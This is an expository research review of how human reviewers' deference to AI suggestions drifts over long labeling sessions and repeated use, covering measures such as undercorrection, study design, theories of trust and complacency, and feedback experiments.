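# How Deference to AI Assistants Changes over Long Labeling Sessions and Repeated Use

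## What deference is and how a change in it is measured

In much of the work of labeling data, reading medical scans, moderating online content and reviewing computer code, an AI system now first suggests a label, finding or decision, and a person then keeps or changes it. In this report, the AI system is the *assistant* and the person who decides is the *reviewer*. A reviewer whose decisions become labels in a dataset is an *annotator*.

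*Deference* means accepting a suggestion because the assistant made it. Some deference is sensible, since a good assistant is often right when a hurried person is wrong. It does harm when the suggestion is wrong and the reviewer would have noticed the mistake alone. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow automated suggestions instead of checking for oneself. Deference also affects AI development, because developers use human judgments, or *oversight labels*, to train, evaluate and monitor their systems. When a reviewer defers, the label partly repeats a machine's output.

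Deference may rise or fall as the same people keep working with the same assistant. Such a change is *drift* if the items and the assistant's accuracy stay the same. Researchers have studied drift much less than deference in a single sitting. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and also found little on how reliance develops over time.

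### From suggestion to label

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a compact version of the workflow with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw a table from a company report and a sentence that gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions for one year and category, "according to the AI". The worker marked the figure correct or incorrect, and some workers also had to enter the correct value when they marked a figure incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. In a working system, where this arrangement is called pre-annotation, the worker's answer would enter a dataset as the label, and the dataset would not show whether the worker had checked a suggestion before accepting it.

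Every decision falls into one of four cells:

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer keeps it | A: right label stands | B: undercorrection |
| Reviewer changes or rejects it | C: overcorrection | D: error caught |

With the letters standing for counts, the three basic rates are:

- undercorrection = B / (B + D), the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer keeps
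- overcorrection = C / (A + C), the share of right suggestions that the reviewer changes or rejects
- acceptance rate = (A + B) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all suggestions that the reviewer keeps

The first two describe the reviewer. The acceptance rate mixes the reviewer with the assistant. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of items, and *u* and *o* are the undercorrection and overcorrection rates, then:

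acceptance rate = *p* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*

### Agreement without deference

Undercorrection is the main measure of deference, but a reviewer who keeps a wrong suggestion might have reached the same wrong answer alone. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of miscopied numbers but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the emissions accounting rules. Missing a copying error suggests that the worker did not look closely, while missing a rule error may only mean that the rule was hard.

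Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build this distinction into their definition of responsiveness. In their model, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. The judge's responsiveness is the probability of following the recommendation when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. Observed agreement is always at least as high as responsiveness because it also includes the cases where the judge would have made the recommended decision anyway. A judge who agrees with the tool 90% of the time might have made the same decision alone in 90% of cases and never follow the tool in the rest, or might have made the same decision alone in half the cases and follow the tool in 80% of the rest.

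Researchers have two ways to find out what a person would have decided alone. One is to ask before showing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. This order allows finer measures, such as how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. In pre-annotation, however, people see the suggestion from the start, so there is no first answer to record. Asking for one changes the task because it makes people think before they see the suggestion.

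The other way is to compare assisted reviewers with people who work on the same items without help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this with a real oversight task at Google DeepMind, where raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. On hard sentences where the assistant had low confidence and gave the wrong verdict, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time. An assisted rater who misjudges 38% of such sentences has therefore shown no deference, and Jain and colleagues count only the mistakes beyond that level as over-reliance.

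### What an acceptance rate hides

Acceptance rates are the easiest figure to collect, because any labeling tool can log them without knowing the right answers. Suppose that an assistant is right on 90% of items, and that a reviewer starts out keeping 40% of its wrong suggestions and rejecting 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions the reviewer keeps 855 right ones and 40 wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 89.5%. Some months later undercorrection has risen to 60% and overcorrection has fallen to 3%. The reviewer now keeps 873 right suggestions and 60 wrong ones, and the acceptance rate is 93.3%. Half as many wrong suggestions again slip through, and the log shows a rise of less than four points. (The share of correct final labels hardly moves either.)

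If the reviewer's behavior stays at the starting values and a software update raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 90%, acceptance rises from 84% to 89.5%. This increase is larger than in the first case, even though the reviewer's behavior has not drifted.

| Situation | Assistant's accuracy | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer at the start | 90% | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
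| Same reviewer after drift | 90% | 60% | 3% | 93.3% |
| Steady reviewer, weaker assistant | 80% | 40% | 5% | 84.0% |
| Steady reviewer, improved assistant | 90% | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |

The two effects can also cancel. If the reviewer drifts as in the second row while the assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, perhaps because the material has become harder, acceptance only moves from 89.5% to 89.6% despite a large rise in deference. Acceptance rates alone therefore cannot establish or rule out drift.

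This ambiguity affects the findings of *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers' approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% over seven months, but the study did not directly measure whether the code improved.

No particular acceptance rate marks the point at which deference becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions in use, and two of them give different results for the reviewer in the example. Under one, reliance is excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the assistant's accuracy. The reviewer comes to meet this definition, because their acceptance rate rises from 89.5% to 93.3% and the assistant is right 90% of the time. Under the other, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The reviewer never comes close to meeting this definition,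 accepting 60% of wrong suggestions and 97% of right ones.

Once undercorrection and overcorrection are both known, signal detection theory can be used to separate changes in *sensitivity*, how well the reviewer tells wrong suggestions from right ones, from changes in the *criterion*, how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the method to language models that act as overseers and accept or reject recommendations, and the same calculation works for a human reviewer. On the standard version of the model, sensitivity in the worked example falls from about 1.90 to 1.63 and the criterion rises from 0.70 to 1.07. The higher criterion alone would have raised undercorrection from 40% to about 55%, and the loss of sensitivity alone would have raised it to about 45%, so this reviewer has mostly grown more reluctant to object. The distinction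 affects the remedy, because a reviewer who can still see the errors needs a reason to reject them, while one who can no longer see them needs rest, training or better evidence. The distinction also appears in an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), where people shown recommendations were about as accurate overall as the other participants but required less evidence before deciding.

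### The need for blind labels: a video-ad review

All of these measures except the acceptance rate depend on knowing which suggestions were wrong. Researchers can insert *planted errors*, suggestions they know to be false, or obtain *blind labels* from people who have not seen the assistant's output. A commercial case shows how important it is to have them for the right items.

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns shopping-catalog pages into 15-second video ads. AI judges flag possible defects, such as garbled print on a label or a suitcase wheel in the wrong place, and a human reviewer must accept or reject each finding. Five reviewers worked through 120 ads with 562 scenes and accepted 75% of the findings that the product looked wrong. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labeled before any judge existed,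 26 of the product judge's 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46.

The gap between the reviewers' 75% acceptance rate and the judge's 46% precision does not measure over-trust, because the two figures come from different sets of ads. If the judge had also been right 46% of the time on the reviewed ads, the reviewers would have accepted at least 53% of its false findings, even if they accepted every true one. But the reviewed ads probably contained more defects, since the judge flagged 70% of their scenes, against 47% of the blind-labeled ones, and flags are right more often where defects are common. Suppose the judge had the same error rates on both sets, catching 26 of every 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagging 30 of every 91 clean ones. A flag rate of 70% then implies that about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right, so the reviewers could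 have accepted 75% of the findings without accepting a false one. Agarwaal and colleagues also say that the two figures need not conflict, and that without blind labels for the reviewed ads they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

The findings strongly influenced reviewers. On 60 of the ads, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the findings on screen, while two reviewers who worked with the findings hidden marked 26% on average. One person worked both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. Some of that gap must come from defects that people overlook until something points to them, and some may come from deference, but nobody can tell from the record how much each contributed.

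The same person's work also changed within the session. With findings hidden, the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad dropped from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings on screen, the share marked wrong on those ads went from 61% to 50% to 59%. The findings may have kept a tiring reviewer alert, or the reviewer's own checking may have faded just as much and the accepted findings hid the decline. The other reviewer who worked without findings showed no such decline, and the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, so it should be treated as a lead to follow up.

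### Time scales and causes

Drift can occur over minutes within one session, over repeated sessions days or weeks apart, or over months of ordinary use. Evidence from one of these timescales does not necessarily apply to the others. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure effects within a single session, which leaves open whether those effects last.

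Deference can change for several reasons, which tend to occur together. A tired reviewer may check less. A reviewer who has grown familiar with the assistant has expectations about it and may also have *habituated*, meaning that they check less after many uneventful approvals. A reviewer may also learn from *ground-truth feedback*, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. Someone in the third hour of a session is both more tired and more experienced than in the first. A break helps separate the effects of fatigue and familiarity, because a night's sleep should relieve fatigue but leave familiarity largely in place. Feedback is easier to isolate because an experimenter can give it to some reviewers and withhold it from others.

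Raji and Liu describe three models of change that roughly match these causes. In the first, responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the person saw a recommendation. In the second, it falls as the tool issues more high-risk warnings, because the person has limited capacity to act on them. This model is the closest of the three to fatigue, though it describes overload from warnings rather than tiredness. In the third, responsiveness falls as the person sees the tool make more mistakes, which requires the person to learn how the cases turned out.

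### What a longitudinal study needs

A study of drift has to follow the same people. Jain and colleagues found that the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two waves of the fact-checking work, and they attribute the gain to practice. But they drew each wave from a common pool of raters and did not report results for a fixed group, so some of the gain could also reflect differences in who took part.

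The study also needs enough known errors at every stage. If a reviewer handles 100 items per stage with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each stage contains only ten errors. The measured change in undercorrection then has a standard error of about 22 points from chance alone, so a real rise from 40% to 60% in one person could not be distinguished from chance. With 50 reviewers, the standard error of the average change falls to about three points, not counting differences in how much each person drifts.

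Researchers must randomize the order of items, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82% of miscopied numbers but 31% of rule errors. At those rates, if rule errors made up a quarter of the mistakes early in a job and three-quarters late in it, undercorrection would rise from 31% to 56% with no change in anyone's behavior. Beck and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the seven tables on which they scored each worker. Researchers must also keep the assistant fixed, or at least record each version and its accuracy.

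An unassisted comparison group shows how the reviewers would have changed anyway. Wang and Baiocchi go further and propose a design, the "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have assistance, some never do, some begin at staggered times and some lose it at staggered times. The assistant runs silently on the unassisted items, so that researchers know what it would have suggested. Invented figures for a yes-or-no label show what the extra groups add. Each cell gives the share of wrong labels on items where the assistant is wrong:

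| Group | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | 30% | 35% |
| Assisted for the first time at that point | 40% | 48% |
| Assisted throughout | 40% | 60% |

Undercorrection among people with constant assistance rises by 20 points. Five of those points also appear in unassisted work, so the assistant does not cause them. Another three arise because wrong suggestions now mislead even a newcomer to the assistant by 13 points, up from 10 early on. The remaining 12 come from repeated exposure, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. If reviewers who lose assistance now do worse than people who never had it, their own skill has declined.

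The design needs at least two reviewers for every time point, and in practice many more. When there are few reviewers, Wang and Baiocchi suggest simply comparing people who always have assistance with people who never do. They warn against a popular alternative that needs fewer reviewers, which is to switch assistance on and off at random from item to item for the same person. If past exposure affects present decisions, the assistant has already influenced how that person reviews the unassisted items, and they review the assisted items with only part of the exposure that full deployment would bring. The estimate is then biased, however many items the trial contains.

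Finally, some participants drop out before a study ends. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models with five daily sessions, had 1,107 participants on the first day, and 999 completed all five. It reports results only for the 992 who finished and passed at least one attention check. This keeps the group constant from day to day but limits the findings to people willing to stay. Averaging over whoever is present at each session can create a false trend. For example, if undercorrection averages 40% across a group of reviewers and the tenth who quit averaged 20%, the average among the rest would be about 42%, even though no one had changed. Comparing the first-session error rates of those who left and those who stayed is a simple way to check for this.

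## Why deference might rise, fall or level off

Theories of drift differ on whether reviewers respond to the assistant's record, the monotony of the work, the rarity of errors or the time and effort that checking takes. Some of the theories predict that deference will fall. Most come from research on industrial control, monitoring and visual search.

### Trust as a running estimate

One influential account treats trust as a running estimate that successes raise and failures lower. Lee and Moray (1992) asked people to run a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust crept up while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after faults at trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray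 fitted the ratings with an equation that Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) reproduce in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*:

Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) + A₁ Performance(*t*) + A₁φ₂ Performance(*t*−1) + A₂ Fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) + a(*t*)

Here *t* counts trials, Performance is the plant's output, Fault records pump faults and a(*t*) is random variation. φ₁ sets how much of the last trial's trust carries over. A₁ and A₂ weight the current output and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ adjust those weights for the previous trial. A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. If φ₁ is 0.5 and one fault lowers trust by 4 points, then without the lagged fault term, trust is still 2 points lower after one trial and 1 point lower after two.

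Deference depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, subtract self-confidence from trust and assume that operators switch between automatic and manual control only when the difference passes a threshold. On this model, deference can rise while trust stays the same, because a tired or out-of-practice reviewer has less confidence in their own judgment. A slow change in trust can also produce a sudden change in behavior when the difference passes the threshold. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the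 reliance of 24 plant operators, although Gao and Lee had tuned some of its parameters to the same data.

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changed after each recommendation when 75 people did a picture-recognition task with a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On a 100-point scale, a right recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Trust fell most when people first chose the right picture but ended up wrong after a wrong recommendation. If the gains and losses stayed at the middle of those ranges, trust would climb to the top of the scale with any aid that was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

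In practice trust tends to level off. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) builds this into a Bayesian model, which predicted people's ratings better than an adapted version of Lee and Moray's linear equation. The reason for the leveling is clearest in the formula that Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use in *The Belief Update Gate* as a benchmark for rational learning:

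believed accuracy = (*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer expects an assistant to be right 70% of the time, gives that expectation the weight of 10 past cases, and updates it after each new case. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the reviewer's estimate of its accuracy reaches 80% after 10 cases and 88% after 100. One more error would lower the estimate by 3.8 percentage points after 10 cases and by 0.8 points after 100. The beliefs people actually report change less smoothly. Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback, though rounding may have hidden small revisions.

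All these models depend on people seeing when the machine fails. Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was right, which annotators seldom learn. Gao and Lee therefore use separate rules for visible and hidden performance. When people can see how the machine performs, their belief about it moves part of the way toward what they see, and when they cannot, it drifts back toward their initial expectation. An annotator without feedback might then keep a first impression indefinitely, or might instead take the absence of bad news as success and trust the machine more with every item.

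### Attention and uneventful success

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain deference through attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and on *complacency*, or insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and concluded that the two overlap. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who has to watch a reliable system while doing another job by hand shifts attention to the manual job. If nothing seems to go wrong, they have no reason to shift it back, and they check the system even less over a long uneventful run. Noticing a failure interrupts this decline.

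The complacency account differs from the trust account because a reviewer may know exactly how often the assistant errs and still fail to check its answers. It also gives less reason to expect experience to help, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and report that simple practice does not overcome it. Their account predicts that undercorrection will rise during uneventful stretches, and faster under a heavy workload. A reviewer with only one task should undercorrect less.

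### Fatigue, rare errors and repetition

*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection during sustained monitoring. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of code reviewers, traces the finding to experiments by Mackworth. If vigilance decrement explains drift, undercorrection should rise within a session and fall after rest. People who work without an assistant should also get worse as the session goes on.

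People can also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show this low-prevalence effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

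A reviewer's targets are wrong suggestions, and a better assistant makes fewer of them. If reviewing worked exactly like Wolfe's task, an improvement from 50% to 99% accuracy would cut wrong suggestions fiftyfold, from 500 per thousand items to 10. The number the reviewer missed would fall only about twelvefold, from 35 to 3. Undercorrection would therefore rise from 7% to 30% of wrong suggestions, even though the final labels would be better.

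The usual explanation of the low-prevalence effect, summarized in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find a target inspect less of the image before answering that it is absent. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this for moving displays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect as a rise in the criterion for reporting a target. If the assistant's error rate is steady, any of these mechanisms should increase undercorrection only while the reviewer is learning how rare errors are.

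Habituation depends on repetition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly give an AI agent permission to continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue from other people's research and do not measure this decline in attention. Habituated responses usually recover partly after a pause, so a weekend off cannot cleanly separate habituation from fatigue. A new screen layout might separate them, because novelty can revive a habituated response without rest.

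Repetition can also reduce deference. When many of an assistant's warnings are false, people may start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A moderator could therefore come to accept an assistant's "no violation" suggestions with little scrutiny while dismissing more of its "violation" flags. Average deference across both kinds of suggestion might not change.

Reviewers may also lose skill over months of using an assistant. Mitchell and colleagues revive Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does, the fewer chances people have to keep up the skills they need when it fails. Reviewers who lose skill should miss more wrong suggestions and do worse work without the assistant.

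### Aversion after a visible error

Seeing an algorithm err can make people avoid it, even when it remains more accurate than they are. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on this *algorithm aversion*. Such aversion would reduce deference after the first obvious mistake and, if the assistant is usually right, increase overcorrection.

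A rational learner also trusts a system less after it makes an error, so a drop in trust is not enough to show aversion. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a construction robot's failures lowered trust by 19.5 points in one task and 20.1 in another. An apology with a sad face restored 44% and 38% of the loss. These drops are several times larger than those Yang and colleagues measured, but participants had only just met the robot, and a large revision is reasonable when there is little earlier experience. A large, lasting drop after one error in a long, good record would be better evidence of aversion.

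Aversion and complacency can both occur in the same job. A reviewer might defer more over a week in which they notice no errors, catch a glaring mistake, check everything for a day and then relax again. An average over the month would hide this pattern. Later experiments directly test how people respond to errors by controlling when the assistant makes them.

### When a check is worth its cost

In a cost-benefit account, reviewers check when they expect it to pay. Suppose a check costs *k* and always finds an error if there is one, a missed error costs *c*, and the suggestion is wrong with probability *q*. Skipping the check costs *q* × *c* on average. Checking therefore pays when:

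*q* > *k* / *c*

If missing an error is 15 times as bad as having to check a suggestion, the break-even error rate is 1/15, or 6.7%. A reviewer who knows that the assistant is wrong less often than this should accept its suggestions unchecked.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops the idea for checks that can miss errors. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If repairing an error costs *R*, the break-even rate is *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*). Above that rate, the best checking time is:

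*V*\* = κ ln(*q* / *q*†)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, so the break-even error rate is 0.85%. A worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if the assistant errs 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it errs 1% of the time. Either way, 0.85% of drafts still contain errors after checking. A more accurate assistant therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate unless its error rate is below 0.85%.

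However, undercorrection, the share of errors the worker misses, changes a great deal. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the worker accepts wrong drafts amounting to 0.85% of the total, the worker misses 8.5% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong and the worker still accepts the same 0.85%, the worker misses 85% of them. A fully rational reviewer can therefore look very deferential after the assistant improves. The low-prevalence effect produces a similar pattern, so the pattern alone does not show which process caused it.

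The model also estimates the time lost to misplaced trust. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. These figures assume that the true error rate is more than ten times the break-even rate. A worker who believes the assistant errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes.

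Lijo tested two predictions on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched from none to nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%. When 30% of the briefs were wrong but Lijo told the model 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. When Lijo told it the true rate, none of the final briefs contained an error. This confirms that a reviewer can follow the arithmetic when its instructions state how many minutes to count for each lookup and missed error, but Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence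 about people.

There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's work against the stakes, as they did in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Lijo cites. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they fitted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and that further checks seemed less worthwhile after repeated success. Some also reported lapses they had not noticed at the time, which are hard to describe as calculated.

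### How skipped checks hide errors

Even a reviewer who follows the cost-benefit rule can go wrong, because checking is also how the reviewer learns the error rate. If the break-even rate is still 6.7% and the assistant is wrong on 10% of items, checking is worthwhile. Checking 100 items takes the effort of 100 checks, while checking none of them lets through 10 errors, whose combined harm is equivalent to the effort of 150 checks.

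Suppose a reviewer checks 60 of the 100 items, chosen at random, and finds 6 errors but misses 4 among the other 40. If the reviewer counts unchecked suggestions as right, the assistant's error rate appears to be 6%, which is below 6.7%, so the reviewer stops checking. The reviewer then finds no more errors, and the apparent error rate falls toward zero. A reviewer who counts only checked items sees 6 errors in 60, or 10%, and keeps checking.

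If reviewers count errors the mistaken way, the outcome depends on how much they check at first. A reviewer who checks 70% of items sees an apparent error rate of 7%, just enough to justify more checking, but at 60% the apparent rate is too low. One tiring afternoon could reduce a reviewer's checking that far, and rest would not restore it, because by then the reviewer would believe it was unnecessary. Gao and Lee describe the same kind of loop in plant control, where an operator's decision to rely on a machine determines what the operator observes next.

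Counting correctly reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the true error rate is 10%, a reviewer who checks 60 random items will by chance find three or fewer errors about 14% of the time, and will wrongly conclude that checking is not worthwhile. Unlike a reviewer who checks too much, who soon sees evidence that it is unnecessary, one who stops checking collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. The reviewer could therefore wait to stop until 44 checked items in a row contain no errors, which is enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6.7%. At a true rate of 10%, any given run of 44 would be free of errors only about 1% of the time.

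Reviewers seldom choose which items to check at random. A reviewer who can spot suspicious suggestions might check 60 of 100 items and find 9 of the 10 errors, leaving 1 among the other 40. The error rate among the unchecked items is then 2.5%, so skipping them is sensible. The decision to skip items should depend on the error rate among those items, which the reviewer can learn only by checking a few of them.

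### Telling learning from fading attention

Rising acceptance is rational learning when a reviewer starts out underestimating the assistant, gathers sound evidence that it is better than expected, and cuts back only the checks that aren't worth the effort. The reviewer should resume checking when the stakes rise or when the remaining checks reveal that the assistant has started to fail.

Reduced effort does not rule out the cost-benefit account. Yu and colleagues interpreted a fall in code reviewers' comments as a sign of habituation, reasoning that well-calibrated reviewers would approve more but inspect just as deeply. Under the cost-benefit account, well-calibrated reviewers would inspect less. Shorter review times are ambiguous for the same reason. Signal detection measures only partly resolve the ambiguity, because a person who chooses to read less evidence also becomes worse at telling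 right suggestions from wrong ones.

A more decisive experiment would tell reviewers the assistant's true error rate at the start and hold constant both that rate and the consequences of missing an error. Reviewers who believe the figure have nothing left to learn about average accuracy, so their checking should stay level. If undercorrection of planted errors still rose, the cause would probably be fatigue, habituation or loss of skill. Rest breaks, a changed presentation and unassisted tests could help distinguish these causes. Reviewers who know the average error rate can still learn which kinds of item the assistant handles well and check those less, so the researchers would also need to prevent this learning or measure undercorrection separately for each kind.

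The table gives the path each theory predicts when the items and the assistant's accuracy stay the same.

| Theory | Expected path of deference | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as a running estimate | Rises or falls toward a level that reflects visible performance, then flattens; dips after errors | Changes follow the errors that reviewers see and shrink with experience |
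| Attention and complacency | Rises through uneventful periods; falls after a noticed failure | The rise is steeper when other tasks compete for attention |
| Vigilance decrement | Rises within a session; recovers with rest | Unassisted reviewers also miss more as the session goes on |
| Low-prevalence effect | Rises while reviewers learn that errors are rare, then levels off | Undercorrection falls when errors become common |
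| Habituation to approvals | Rises with repetition; recovers partly after a pause | A new presentation restores checking |
| Cry-wolf effect | Falls as false warnings accumulate | Reviewers reject more warnings but not more reassuring suggestions |
| Algorithm aversion | Falls after a visible error and recovers slowly | One error outweighs a long good record, and overcorrection rises |
| Loss of skill | Rises over months | Performance without the assistant declines |
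| Cost-benefit checking with sound evidence | Rises or falls toward the level that pays, then flattens | Checking responds to stakes and to accurate information about errors |
| Cost-benefit checking that counts unchecked items as right | Rises until checking stops, then stays high | Rest changes little, but revealing errors among skipped items restores checking |

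## Experiments on feedback and the timing of the assistant's errors

Reviewers can learn from an assistant's mistakes only if they find out about them, and annotators seldom do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues compared people who learned the right answers during the task with people who did not.

### Five conversations with an advisor

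Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an advisor by text message and answered those five again. The advisor, usually a language model, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the advisor's answer. Participants in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

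The last three columns give the share of people who switched in the fifth conversation, according to the advisor's earlier record:

| Experiment | Source of advice | People | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
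| 3 | Language model | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Language model | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment measures deference most clearly. Participants had already answered its fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, when the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Nearly everyone who switched therefore gave up a right answer because of the advice. With feedback, 67% of people followed an advisor that had been helpful and 21% followed one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

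Far more people switched in the first two experiments, where the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. Those two experiments took place at different times, so differences between their participants might have caused the contrast between them. The third experiment ruled this out by assigning feedback at random.

Pre-annotation rarely involves an argument, so it resembles the hints more than the conversations. Each hint was a single message that named an answer as correct. Hints swayed fewer people than conversations did, but in both cases the advisor's track record mattered only when people received feedback.

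### Feedback can also increase deference

Jones and colleagues stress that people need feedback to stop trusting a bad advisor. Their figures also show a downside of feedback when the advisor is good. When the advisor was wrong after four helpful conversations, 67% of people with feedback gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of people without it. With 39 to 61 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The people with feedback had correctly learned that the advisor was right four times out of four, so they followed it when it was wrong.

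Feedback therefore brings annotators' deference closer to the level the assistant's record seems to justify. Many assistants in use have good records, and an annotator who learns that an assistant is usually right may check its suggestions less, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But knowing the assistant's average accuracy does not help the annotator spot which suggestions are wrong.

A general reluctance to take advice can help when the advice is wrong but hurt when it is right, and a general willingness can do the reverse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 244 people each made 24 judgments about art with AI advice that was wrong five times. People who gave more correct final answers on those five items tended to give fewer on the other 19.

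Feedback could reduce undercorrection without this trade-off if it taught people where the assistant fails, for example that it often confuses two reporting years. Jones and colleagues could not test this because they assigned their advisors' errors without tying them to a particular kind of question.

### Reliance that starts high

Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin cautiously and defer more as the advisor proved itself. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the language model in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human advisor. With a helpful model, the figure was 90% by the last conversation, an increase that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the share of people who deferred in a disagreement fell over four conversations from 77% to 54% with a mixed advisor,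 and from 56% to 35% with an unhelpful one.

The conclusion that trust "is lost rather than gained" is slightly too strong. In the fourth experiment's main comparison, advisors argued for true answers most of the time in the first conversation but only half the time in the last. True answers are easier to defend, so this inflated the success rate in the first conversation. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with the same balance of true and false answers, a helpful record raised the model's success from 74% to 90%. That analysis was exploratory, and the increase was uncertain in another version.

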